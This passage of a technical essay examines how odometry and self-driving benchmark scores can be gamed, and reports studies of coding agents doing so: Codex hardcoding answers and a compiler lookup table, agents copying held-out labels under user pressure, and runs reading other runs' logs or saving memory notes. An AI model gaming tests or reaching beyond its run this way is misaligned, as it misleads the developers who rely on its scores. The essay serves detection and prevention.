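$$\sqrt{0.9\times5^2+0.1\times30^2}=10.6\text{ cm}$$

If the agent changes the program to output no position when it is tracking too few points, the blurred frames drop out of the score and ATE falls to 5 cm. The robot then has no position estimate for a tenth of the recording. Withholding a bad estimate can be sensible if the robot can rely on other sensors, but ATE does not penalize the missing positions.

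Many systems leave gaps in their trajectories even when no agent is trying to lower the score. *Princeton365* (2025) notes that ORB-SLAM may produce no positions for the first couple of hundred frames while it initialises. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) warns that matching positions by timestamp within a tolerance can also reduce the number scored. A change in timestamps can therefore affect both which frames count and what the scorer compares them with.

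Some scoring rules allow larger parts of a recording to go unscored. *VOCA* (2026) scores every frame for most systems, but only the largest map for systems such as ORB-SLAM3 that start a new map after losing track. This is reasonable because each new map has its own origin. But a system that loses track 70% of the way through a recording may be scored on the first 70% alone. An agent could lower the error by making the software declare tracking lost sooner, before the worst position estimates enter the map.

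*Princeton365* combines accuracy and coverage, the share of frames that have an estimated position, by taking the harmonic mean of the two percentages. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while coverage drops from 100% to 60%, the combined score falls from 82% to 69%. Smaller omissions can still raise the score. If leaving out the worst tenth of the frames raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, the combined score rises from 75% to 82%.

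Scoring two versions only on frames for which both have an estimate can leave out the frames that matter most, even though it seems fairer. Li and colleagues had this problem in another experiment, on simulated control of the plasma in a fusion reactor. Over all the steps each controller survived, one modelled on an existing reactor's controller had a lower tracking error (4.42) than the agents' controller (4.65). When they cut every run off where an uncontrolled plasma would have failed, the order reversed, and the agents' controller had the lower error (2.86 against 2.99). Controllers that survive longer go through more of the difficult steps near failure, which raises their measured error. The shorter period corrects for this but discards the late steps, where the two controllers differ most, so Li and colleagues report both results.

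### Averaging the errors

In the recording with the blurred stretch, the root-mean-square error is 10.6 cm, the mean is 7.5 cm and the median is 5 cm. The Munich script can print all three. An agent asked to reduce "the average error" could switch from the root-mean-square error to the median and report a fall of more than half.

An agent can also lower the score through how it averages over scenes, especially when the system fails outright on some of them. In the six-scene example, leaving out the 18 cm scene as a failure would reduce the mean from 10.0 to 8.4 cm. The same problem arises in ordinary research. *FAST-LIVO2* (2024) introduces a system combining laser, camera and motion sensors and compares it with several others on 25 recordings. One of them, LVI-SAM, failed completely on nine. The paper marks each failure with a cross but still reports an average error for LVI-SAM. Such an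 average must either leave out the failures or substitute a number for them, and either choice could change a ranking.

### A false gain in an agent-built SLAM system

Most of the apparent gain in the SLAM experiment by Li and colleagues came from timestamps. The researchers gave FAST-LIVO2 to PRAXIST, their system for running coding agents in successive rounds that build on earlier findings. Eight agents running on the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro worked in each round, and the archived record covers 43 rounds over 146 hours. The agents tested their changes on 100-second windows and then on full recordings from the NTU VIRAL dataset.

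The agents' version skips some camera updates when the laser data are enough, but never more than three in a row. It also rejects new map points that nearly duplicate existing ones. The scorer aligned each path by rotating and shifting it, without rescaling it, and matched timestamps within 20 ms.

The table shows the errors on four of the fourteen recordings and the mean. The last column is the number of positions scored for the agents' version divided by the number scored for the stock version.

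| Recording | Stock version | Agents' version | Ratio of scored positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| eee_03 | 7.25 cm | 3.22 cm | 0.79 |
| nya_02 | 8.56 cm | 3.53 cm | 1.76 |
| nya_03 | 8.48 cm | 3.39 cm | 0.99 |
| tnp_03 | 9.78 cm | 9.79 cm | 0.84 |
| Mean of 14 | 9.37 cm | 5.01 cm | 1.03 |

The stock version stamped each position with the time it was published instead of the time of the laser measurement. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues changed only the timestamp setting, keeping the compiled program and the trajectory the same. The error changed by a factor of 1.74 to 1.80. Dividing the stock version's mean error of 9.37 cm by these factors gives 5.2 to 5.4 cm, already close to the 5.01 cm of the agents' version.

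The comparison under one timestamp rule is consistent with this. It covers the ten recordings where both versions produced the same number of positions, so Li and colleagues could match them without interpolating. The average difference fell from 45% in the raw scores to 0.09%, in the stock version's favor. They left the usual column of percentage improvements out of their results and claim only that accuracy did not get worse.

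Differences in coverage are a less likely explanation for the false gain. The coverage ratio averaged 1.03 and ranged from 0.79 to 1.76, but the error fell sharply at both extremes. It also fell by 40 to 60% on six recordings where the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.03. However, the two versions were not scored on the same positions, and four recordings had no re-matched comparison.

The tie on tnp_03 is also hard to interpret. If late timestamps usually inflate the stock version's error by three-quarters, the agents' version could actually be less accurate despite the equal score. But the delay could just as well have had little effect on that flight.

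Several other controls are missing. Each result comes from one accepted run per version and recording. Li and colleagues repeated some runs, including one of the stock version on eee_02 and one of the agents' version on rtp_01, without first setting a rule for which run to accept. They tested the separate parts of the agents' change on only one to three recordings. One test skipped images at regular intervals to check whether the laser-based rule was better than simple thinning. But it also switched off the filter on map points, so it can't isolate the effect of either part. Relative pose error over windows of 1 to 30 seconds was better on some recordings and worse on others.

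Published errors for the stock system vary by a similar amount. On the recording eee_01, the *FAST-LIVO2* paper gives an error of 6.8 cm, and Li and colleagues measured 5.82 cm. Intel's *LIVO SLAM* documentation cites a reference value of 2.71 cm from the system's code repository, slightly below the 2.79 cm of the agents' version. Different timestamps, code versions or other scoring choices could explain these differences. An agent that reached 2.8 cm would appear to have more than halved the original paper's error without improving on the repository's result.

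### Why new scenes would not reveal it

The timestamp effect is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Accurate positions lower ATE, so a low ATE is usually a sign of accuracy, but changing the timestamps can also lower ATE without making the positions more accurate.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Stamping positions with the measurement time is good practice, and an agent or engineer might adopt it to help other software combine the positions with sensor data. The search loop then keeps the change because the error fell, and attributes the improvement to whatever else was in the same version. It would do the same if the change were a deliberate trick.

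Adding recordings averages out luck, but not the effect of a timestamp rule. If the stock version stamps positions late, it will do so in every new building, and the same scorer will give it a higher error there too. In the corridor example, a held-out recording with the same motion would again give 5 cm for one version and 3 cm for the other. Extra recordings would only make the false gain look more certain. In the PRAXIST case, if neither version tended to score better, the chance of a given version having the lower error on at least 13 of 14 independent recordings would be about 1 in 1,100. A significance test would correctly rule out chance, but a developer could still wrongly conclude that accuracy had improved.

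### Checks on the scoring

The developer can do most of the useful checks by re-scoring saved trajectories. The first is to apply the same timestamp rule to every version. Ideally, the agent's program returns a frame number with each position, and the scorer looks up the measurement time in the original recording. Software that estimates a continuous path can instead supply positions at a fixed list of times. *Real-time Event-camera Stereo Visual Odometry via Keytime Gaussian Process Regression* takes this approach, evaluating the estimated and true paths at shared timestamps.

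For trajectories that already have timestamps, the developer can score each version at a range of time offsets, such as −50 to +50 ms. In the corridor example, the late-stamped version would have its lowest error at −20 ms and the corrected one at zero. Different best offsets suggest that the versions timestamp their positions differently. The agent shouldn't control the offset, because it could then tune it to lower the score.

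Evaluators should also fix the set of scored frames before the search starts and penalize each missing position. If a missing position counts as a 50 cm error, withholding the blurred tenth of the recording raises the score from 10.6 to 16.5 cm instead of lowering it to 5 cm. Evaluators should still report coverage separately, because the size of the penalty is arbitrary. The VSLAM-LAB framework of Fontan and colleagues reports the number of frames with an estimate, the number used for ATE and the total. The number used for ATE can be lower than the other two for innocent reasons, such as gaps in the motion-capture data.

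Relative pose error can reveal a timestamp effect because a constant delay moves the start and end of each interval by the same amount. On the corridor trip, the effect cancels except in intervals that include the turn. A large fall in ATE with little change in relative error is therefore a reason to examine the scoring, but not proof of a fault. Closing a loop can produce the same pattern, since it can straighten the whole path while barely changing the motion from one second to the next.

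A same-binary control is the clearest way to test whether a particular setting affects the score. The developer keeps the compiled program and its estimated positions fixed, changes only the suspected setting, and scores the result again. Any difference must then come from the scoring. This control measures the size of the false effect, but a fair comparison of the two versions is needed to tell whether the agent's other changes helped. For the PRAXIST case, Li and colleagues specify that this would require building both versions from the same source code and running them again on all fourteen recordings with the same timestamp rule.

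## Displacement error as a measure of driving

Motion planning has many right answers, unlike odometry, where the camera can only have been in one place at a time. A planner for a self-driving car decides where the car should go over the next few seconds, and several paths may be equally safe. Researchers have often scored planners by how far their planned paths are from the recorded path of a human driver. An agent that reduces this distance can make the planner worse at driving, even if the scorer works correctly and the distance also falls on new recordings.

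### Distance from the human driver's path

Let $p_i$ be the planned position at the $i$-th of $n$ future moments, and $q_i$ the position the human driver had reached by then. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert p_i-q_i\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert p_n-q_n\rVert$$

The scorer doesn't align the paths, because both start at the car's current position. Papers that use nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, call the distance "L2 error" and usually measure it up to three seconds ahead. They don't all compute it the same way, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

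Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s. Over three seconds, the human driver moves 1.5 m to the left, passes the van with 40 cm to spare and starts to move back. The table compares three other plans for the same period, scored every half second. The first two follow the human's path except at two of the six points, where they are 50 cm to one side of it.

| Plan | ADE | FDE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
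| Moves over by only 1 m | 0.17 m | 0 m | Hits the van |
| Moves over by 2 m | 0.17 m | 0 m | Passes with 90 cm to spare |
| Follows the human's line at 9 m/s | 1.76 m | 3.0 m | Passes with 40 cm to spare |

Displacement error does not depend on direction, so a deviation of 50 cm towards the van adds the same error as one of 50 cm away from it. The slightly slower plan is safe, but its average error is ten times that of the plan that crashes.

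### Open-loop and closed-loop scoring

In open-loop scoring, the planner receives recorded sensor data and returns a plan, and the scorer compares the plan with what the human driver did. The car then follows its recorded path regardless of the plan. In closed-loop scoring, a simulator carries out the first part of the plan, and the planner plans again from wherever the car ends up.

Suppose each plan drifts 5 cm to the side in its first half second. In an open-loop test the drift never exceeds 5 cm at that point, because every new plan starts from the human's position. In a closed-loop test, the offset $e_k$ after $k$ steps follows

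$$e_{k+1}=(1+g)\,e_k+5\text{ cm}$$

where $g$ describes how the planner responds to being off course. If it neither corrects the offset nor makes it worse ($g=0$), the car is 1.5 m off after 15 seconds. If unfamiliar positions confuse the planner and each step adds another 10% of the offset, the car is 8.2 m off and has probably left the road. A planner that corrects a fifth of the offset at each step never strays more than 25 cm. All three would have the same open-loop error.

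Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two models with identical prediction errors could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

### Planning without cameras on nuScenes

Two studies from 2023 showed that a planner could score well on nuScenes while knowing very little about the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a small network with no camera or laser input. It received 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and output a path for the next three seconds.

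The network's average L2 error was 0.29 m. VAD, a much more complex planner that used cameras as well as the car's motion, had an error of 0.37 m, and UniAD, another camera-based planner, had an error of 1.03 m. With only past positions and headings as input, the small network's error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35 m, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29 m. The command contained part of the answer, because it was "left" or "right" whenever the human driver would move more than 2 m to that side in the next three seconds.

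VAD had a lower collision rate than Zhai and colleagues' network, 0.14% against 0.19%, but they note that this difference amounts to two or three of 4,819 samples. The collision check was also coarse enough to flag about 2% of the human drivers' own paths as collisions. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" and intended it only as a test of the metric.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions because a human driver had produced them. They called their network Ego-MLP and scored it and several other planners with the same implementation of the metrics. They also added a curb collision rate, which measures how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

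| Planner | Cameras | Car's own motion | L2 error | Collisions | Curb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

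Without data on the car's own motion, both camera-based planners had a higher L2 error than a baseline that drives straight on. When Li, Yu and colleagues gave the full version of VAD blank images, it could no longer detect objects, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 m.

An agent scored on L2 error would have rejected a change that reduced curb collisions. Training the researchers' own camera-based planner to recognise the road layout cut curb collisions from 4.26% to 2.60% but raised L2 error from 0.55 to 0.96 m. Optimising for collision rate can also increase curb collisions. UniAD's optional final step, which moves the path away from other road users, reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised curb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%. The curb measure isn't safe to optimise alone either, since a planner that hardly moves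 scores very well on it.

### When better imitation means worse driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested planners in closed loop, which the nuScenes studies did not do. It used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. nuPlan's open-loop score combines displacement and heading errors over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort during a 15-second simulation. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which other vehicles react to the car.

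| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77. PDM-Open, a simple network whose only inputs are the car's motion and the centre line of its route, had the best open-loop score. In one simulation it extrapolated its own small errors until the car left the road. IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, drove better than every learned planner but sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver.

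PDM-Closed has an advantage in this comparison because it simulates 15 possible plans and picks the best by a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. Part of its score of 92 may therefore come from optimising for the test metric. That doesn't explain IDM's result, since IDM follows a fixed rule.

Changing a single setting could also move the open-loop and closed-loop scores in opposite directions. Lowering IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 and cut its closed-loop score from 77 to 54. An agent tuning IDM to raise its open-loop score would have kept the change.

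Dauner and colleagues doubled the open-loop score of PDM-Closed, from 42 to 84, without changing how it drives. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so they kept those seconds unchanged and trained a network to make the rest more like a human's path. The closed-loop score stayed at 92. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores.

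### Why new recordings do not expose the shortcut

Testing on held-out scenes would not have exposed the blind networks, because researchers had already scored them on recordings outside the training set. Their low error generalised because cars usually keep moving as they already are. Li, Yu and colleagues found that 73.9% of the driving in the nuScenes data is straight ahead.

Simple extrapolation works well for a few seconds even when a driver is slowing down or speeding up. Suppose a planner extrapolates with constant acceleration, but the acceleration changes at a steady rate $j$. After $t$ seconds the predicted position is off by $jt^3/6$. For $j=0.2$ m/s³, the error is 3 cm after one second and 90 cm after three, and the average over six half-second steps is 31 cm. The planner needs no information about whether there is a pedestrian ahead to achieve this. Another thousand ordinary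 recordings would give about the same figure, since the same physics and driving habits apply to them.

The generalisation gap can therefore be close to zero. The planner has a low displacement error even in places it has never seen, but that error is a poor measure of how well it drives.

Testing on harder scenes makes displacement error a somewhat better measure of driving. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that leaves out scenes where continuing at the same speed and heading works well. But on 396 nuPlan scenarios filtered this way, the distance-based open-loop score still agreed poorly with closed-loop driving.

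### What displacement error can still measure

Open-loop tests take few resources to run, are repeatable, and use real sensor data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes them as useful for measuring how well a model fits recorded paths, but not as final evidence of driving quality. Dauner and colleagues suggest comparing only about the first two seconds of the plan, which affect the car's next movements. They think longer forecasts may be useful for simulating other traffic.

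The best argument for keeping displacement error in a search loop is that an agent usually compares versions of one planner. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work from Waymo in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures as models of one design grew and trained on more data, but the relationship did not hold across designs. It may not hold for an agent's edits either, since an agent can change the design, and the IDM example shows that changing even one setting can undo it.

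Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and closed-loop driving score across seven planners of different designs, but the figures in their table give −0.14. A useful error measure would correlate strongly and negatively with driving score. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

### Scores based on driving outcomes

NAVSIM replaced distance from the human with the PDM Score, named after the planner family that includes PDM-Closed. The planner produces one four-second plan. A simulated controller then steers the car along it while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for a scene is

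$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\cdot\mathrm{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car has no at-fault collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it has any other at-fault collision. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress relative to a rule-based planner, TTC measures whether the car comes too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. In the parked-van example, the plan that hits the van scores 0. The plan at 9 m/s scores about 0.96 if it makes 90% of the possible progress and passes every other check.

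A blind network scored 65.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM's filtered test scenes, compared with 84.0 for the best camera-based planners in the original study and 94.8 for human drivers. The PDM Score also matched closed-loop results more closely than nuPlan's open-loop score did. As *S2Planner* (2026) stresses, the planner makes only one plan per scene. The test therefore can't measure how a planner recovers from its own errors, although some papers, such as *FlowR2A* (2026), call it closed-loop.

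Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, addressed this in the second version of NAVSIM:

1. Score the plan for the real scene.
2. Ask for new plans from computer-generated views of nearby positions the car might have reached, about 12 per scene.
3. Average the scores of the new plans, giving most weight to positions near the end of the first plan.
4. Multiply this average by the first score.

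The extended score also covers traffic lights, lane keeping and driving in the right direction. Across 83 planners, a reduced version accounted for 80% of the variance in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best one-stage test. Average displacement error had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the result extends to real vehicles, and their simulated traffic follows simple rules.

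Planners have more room to improve on the newer test. In *DriveTTO* (2026), one planner that searches for a better path while driving scored 94.7 on the original NAVSIM test, about the human level, but 55.6 on the second version's hard scenes. On the March 2026 leaderboard for those scenes, a blind network scored 14.1.

Full closed-loop simulation is the more direct test. Bench2Drive runs planners on 220 short routes in an artificial world. HUGSIM reconstructs real scenes from photographs, and its surrounding vehicles react to the car, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes HUGSIM's score as average safety and comfort multiplied by the share of the route completed.

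Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the PDM Score and Bench2Drive's driving score. This is encouraging, but it is based on published results for only eight planners. SafeDrive, a cautious planner, ranked third on the PDM Score but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises driving too slowly.

For Waymo's *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 clips of rare situations and had experts rate three possible paths in each from 0 to 10. They object to displacement error because it accepts only one path. They also object to the PDM Score because it needs labelled objects, which makes a flock of birds hard to handle, and because it penalises leaving the road even in an emergency.

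The Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely a plan matches paths that experts have rated. According to the formula in *SimWAM* (2026), a plan that matches none of them still gets at least 4. An unrated and possibly dangerous path can therefore score higher than one the experts rated 2. The test is also open-loop, so it doesn't show what happens after the planner's first mistake.

### Over-optimising the newer scores

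Developers now use the PDM Score for training as well as testing, as in *FlowR2A*. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined how optimising for the score affects driving.

The researchers first looked for behaviour that the original PDM Score does not measure. It gives no weight to driving direction, so they shifted planned paths sideways into oncoming lanes without changing their speed. In 42 matched pairs, the wrong-way plans went an average of 8.8 m against traffic, but the mean score changed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comfort check was nearly as uninformative, because only 0.14% of the plans failed it.

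They then compared planners trained to imitate humans with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. For the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive, this training used the PDM Score as its reward and raised the score from 0.863 to 0.905. But lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802, and the measured wobble in the planned heading more than tripled. The gain disappeared on the hard scenes of NAVSIM's second version. Another planner, NoRD, was also trained on the PDM Score, but it improved on most of the separate measures and kept its gain on the hard scenes. It started from a much lower score, 0.738, so it had more real faults to correct.

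The closed-loop results depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. Zhu and colleagues ran the same 288 difficult scenes in two settings, with the same traffic and scoring rules. In one, a controller steered a simple model of a car along each plan. In the other, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

| Planner | Change in score with a controller | Change with exact playback |
|---|---|---|
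| ReCogDrive, smaller | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 with exact playback, but lowered it from 66 to 27 with the controller. This may be because the controller smooths out faults in the plans, but Zhu and colleagues did not isolate the cause. In an earlier set of playback runs, most of Qwen-Drive's plans slowed the car down, but each new plan tended to replace the previous plan's intended speed with a higher one, a pattern that a test of a single plan can't reveal.

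A real car can't follow a plan exactly, so simulating with the controller may be more realistic. But a gain that turns into a large loss when the simulator executes plans differently is poor evidence of better driving. None of these planners came from a coding agent, but an agent that keeps any change that raises the PDM Score would be optimising the same number. The developer can run each accepted version in both settings, record driving direction, lane keeping and road departures separately, and keep them out of the score the agent sees.

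## Agents that write evaluation answers into their programs

Besides tuning a program, an agent that can edit its source code can also hard-code corrections or complete answers for particular recordings. The scorer still works as intended. The reported positions are closer to the true ones, but only on recordings the program can identify.

In the six-scene example, the long corridor has the highest error, 18 cm. Suppose most of this error arises because the software overstates distances by 2% on a straight 30 m drive, and correcting the scale would reduce it to 5 cm. The agent could look for the cause, or it could add a rule that shrinks the path by 2% whenever a recording has exactly 5,412 frames, as the corridor recording does. The rule lowers the corridor's error to 5 cm and the mean over the six scenes from 10.0 to 7.8 cm, but the robot navigates any other building exactly as before.

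The search loop accepts such rules more readily than ordinary changes to a setting. Shrinking every path by 2% would raise the error in scenes where the scale was already right. A rule tied to one recording can't affect the other five, so the agent can add one for each scene without raising the error elsewhere. In the earlier model with five bright scenes and a dim one, a separate corner threshold for each scene would lower the mean error 0.45 cm further than the best shared threshold.

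Lowering the corner threshold in dim images is a reasonable condition because it may help in any dim room. A rule that lowers it only when the average brightness is between 41.2 and 41.4 probably fits a single recording. Many rules fall between these two and are hard to classify from the code alone. A lookup table is easier to recognise. The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the first image. If the hash matches one of six stored values, the program returns a stored trajectory and ignores the rest of the video, so ATE could be close to zero.

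### Where an agent can find the answers

The scorer needs the ground truth, so the ground-truth files are often on the same computer as the agent. Even if the agent can't read them, it can compute good answers itself. It could run a slow offline reconstruction from the images, like the one Galvão and colleagues used as their reference, on the six recordings overnight and store the resulting paths.

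An agent can also work out corrections from the scores alone. Leaving alignment aside, $n\,\mathrm{ATE}^2$ is the sum of the squared distances between the $n$ estimated positions $p_i$ and the true positions $q_i$. Suppose the agent moves all $m$ positions in one stretch of the path by a distance $\delta$ in the $x$ direction. The sum then changes by

$$2\delta\sum_{i\in\text{stretch}}(p_i-q_i)_x+m\delta^2$$

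The agent knows $\delta$ and $m$, so it can solve for the average error of that stretch in the $x$ direction. With ten stretches and three directions, it needs 30 tests plus one of the unchanged path. If ATE is 10 cm and each shift is 10 cm, the agent can work out each average to within about a centimetre from scores rounded to the nearest millimetre. Subtracting these averages would remove most of the slow drift from that recording.

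The developer can detect many special cases by changing a recording in ways that shouldn't matter, such as dropping the first frame or adding an hour to every timestamp. If the program has no special cases, its error should stay within its normal run-to-run variation. With one frame missing, the corridor rule above would no longer apply, and the error would return to 18 cm. Dropping a frame would not reveal a rule based on brightness, because the brightness would hardly change.

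### Two studies with the same two agents

The closest documented case comes from Askarbekuly and colleagues, although their task was text alignment. The program has to identify the Quran verses in a speech transcript and divide the words between them, or reject the recording if it contains no recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates for these three jobs, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, running each three times.

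In the first study, the agents could see their scores on all 258 recordings. Codex's programs averaged 0.007 and Claude Code's 0.078. All six runs arrived at the same general method. After 13 experiments, by which point Claude Code's runs had all stopped, Codex was ahead by much less, scoring 0.026 to 0.044 against 0.062 to 0.088. Codex then continued for up to 30 experiments and wrote special cases for many of the remaining failures. One of its programs matched a garbled transcript directly to the correct verse. Another merged two groups of words only if certain other words were missing, a condition written for one recording. Claude Code refused to add special cases for individual recordings.

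Because each verse has a six-digit identifier, the researchers could measure hardcoding by counting the different six-digit strings in each final program. Codex's three programs contained 19, 39 and 41, while Claude Code's contained none. This count could include a few legitimate constants, but anyone can repeat it. The method would be harder to apply to odometry software, which needs many numbers for purposes such as camera calibration.

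The scorer had made hardcoding easy by printing the correct verses after each failure. Two of Codex's programs scored better than the official answers, which scored 0.008 because two of the labels were inconsistent. A similar warning sign in odometry would be an error well below that of the ground truth. If the ground truth is only accurate to about 1 cm, a program with an ATE of 2 mm is probably reproducing its errors.

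In the second study, the researchers split the recordings into 151 visible and 107 held-out ones. This time, Codex's final programs contained no hardcoded verses. The table shows averages over three runs, and two of its rows exclude the error for failing to reject a recording.

| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Score on visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Score on held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
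| Held-out score without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Gap between visible and held-out scores | 0.052 | 0.231 |
| Gap without rejection errors | 0.052 | 0.065 |

Codex's gap was 4.5 times as large as Claude Code's, but 93% of the difference came from one mistake by one Codex program. Only two held-out recordings contained no recitation, so failing to reject one of them added 0.5 to that run's score and 0.167 to the three-run average.

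On the main job of finding and dividing verses, Codex's method transferred better. Its three held-out scores ranged from 0.079 to 0.088, while Claude Code's ranged from 0.080 to 0.153. Codex's long search for lower visible scores doesn't seem to have hurt its performance on new recordings. Three runs per agent on one task are weak evidence about either agent in general, but they show that an agent that hardcodes answers may also have found a good method. A developer who finds stored answers should therefore remove them and test what remains before discarding the program.

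The researchers can't say which change stopped the hardcoding because they made four at once:

- They kept some recordings out of the loop.
- They removed the correct answers from the failure reports.
- They told both agents about the held-out recordings and warned them that memorised answers wouldn't transfer.
- They isolated each run from the others.

Askarbekuly and colleagues credit the warning in their conclusion, but they say in their discussion that the experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes. Removing the answers from the reports could have been enough by itself. They say the most useful follow-up would be to vary only whether the agents know about the held-out set.

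They added the isolation after a Codex run read earlier logs and another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. The instructions had not forbidden either action. The researchers discarded the affected runs of the second study and drew up five rules for such experiments:

1. Score the final program on data that the loop never touches, and report the gap for each run.
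2. Show inputs and predictions in failure reports, but never the correct answers.
3. Start each run from a fresh copy with no history, logs, test data or work from other runs.
4. Check the agent's memory, global settings and account for information carried over between runs.
5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down the hypotheses in advance.

Under the second rule, an odometry scorer shouldn't print true positions or the direction of the error in each frame. The 31-test calculation above shows that this information can still leak if the agent can submit edited paths and read precise scores.

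### Pressing for a better score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users keep asking for better results in *Chasing the Public Score*. They adapted 34 Kaggle tasks involving tables, text and images. The agent's workspace contained a public evaluation set with its labels, while the labels of a private set stayed hidden. Giving the agent the public labels is like leaving the ground-truth trajectories in the odometry agent's folder. After each of up to 30 rounds, an automated user message gave the public score and asked for another improvement.

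In a preliminary test on census data, agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% accuracy on the public examples in all ten runs, but their average accuracy on the private examples stayed near 81%.

In the main experiment, 403 of 1,326 runs exploited the public labels. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for each model family fit the lower number better.) Twelve of the 13 models did so at least once, and every task had at least one such run. A language model identified the exploits by reading the agents' code. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers 92% of the time on a sample that both checked, and it missed more exploits than it wrongly reported.

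Agents copied the labels straight into the predictions in 52.6% of exploitative rounds and trained on them in 47.0%, and in some rounds they did both. The GPT models mostly copied the labels, while the Claude models mostly trained on them. Training is harder to spot because it leaves no list of answers in the source code. A neural network in an odometry program could store six paths in its weights in the same way.

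The researchers then varied the tone of the messages, using four agents on three tasks. Each row below therefore represents only 12 runs.

| User pressure | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Low, with polite encouragement | 25% | 19.7 |
| Medium | 58% | 8.2 |
| High, demanding a clear jump in score | 75% | 4.1 |
| Very high, with swearing | 42% | 12.2 |

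Exploits appeared earlier as pressure rose from low to high, but with abusive messages they appeared later than under high pressure. Results on private data were also worst with abusive messages. With so few runs, the reversal could be chance, but the difference between low and high pressure is large. An agent in an unattended search loop receives no angry messages. An instruction to continue until the error falls might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this for odometry.

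Forbidding the agents from using the public labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%, or one run in 12. A milder reminder to treat the labels as part of a held-out test reduced it only to 75%. In one run with the milder reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels but then copied them into its answers. It scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.01 on the private data.

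The odometry developer can't use the same ban word for word, because the job is to tune on the six scenes. The instruction would have to forbid stored positions and any code that depends on which recording is playing.

### How often coding agents do this

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. One Codex run, which was supposed to build a C compiler, used an existing compiler to work out the results of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden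 ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

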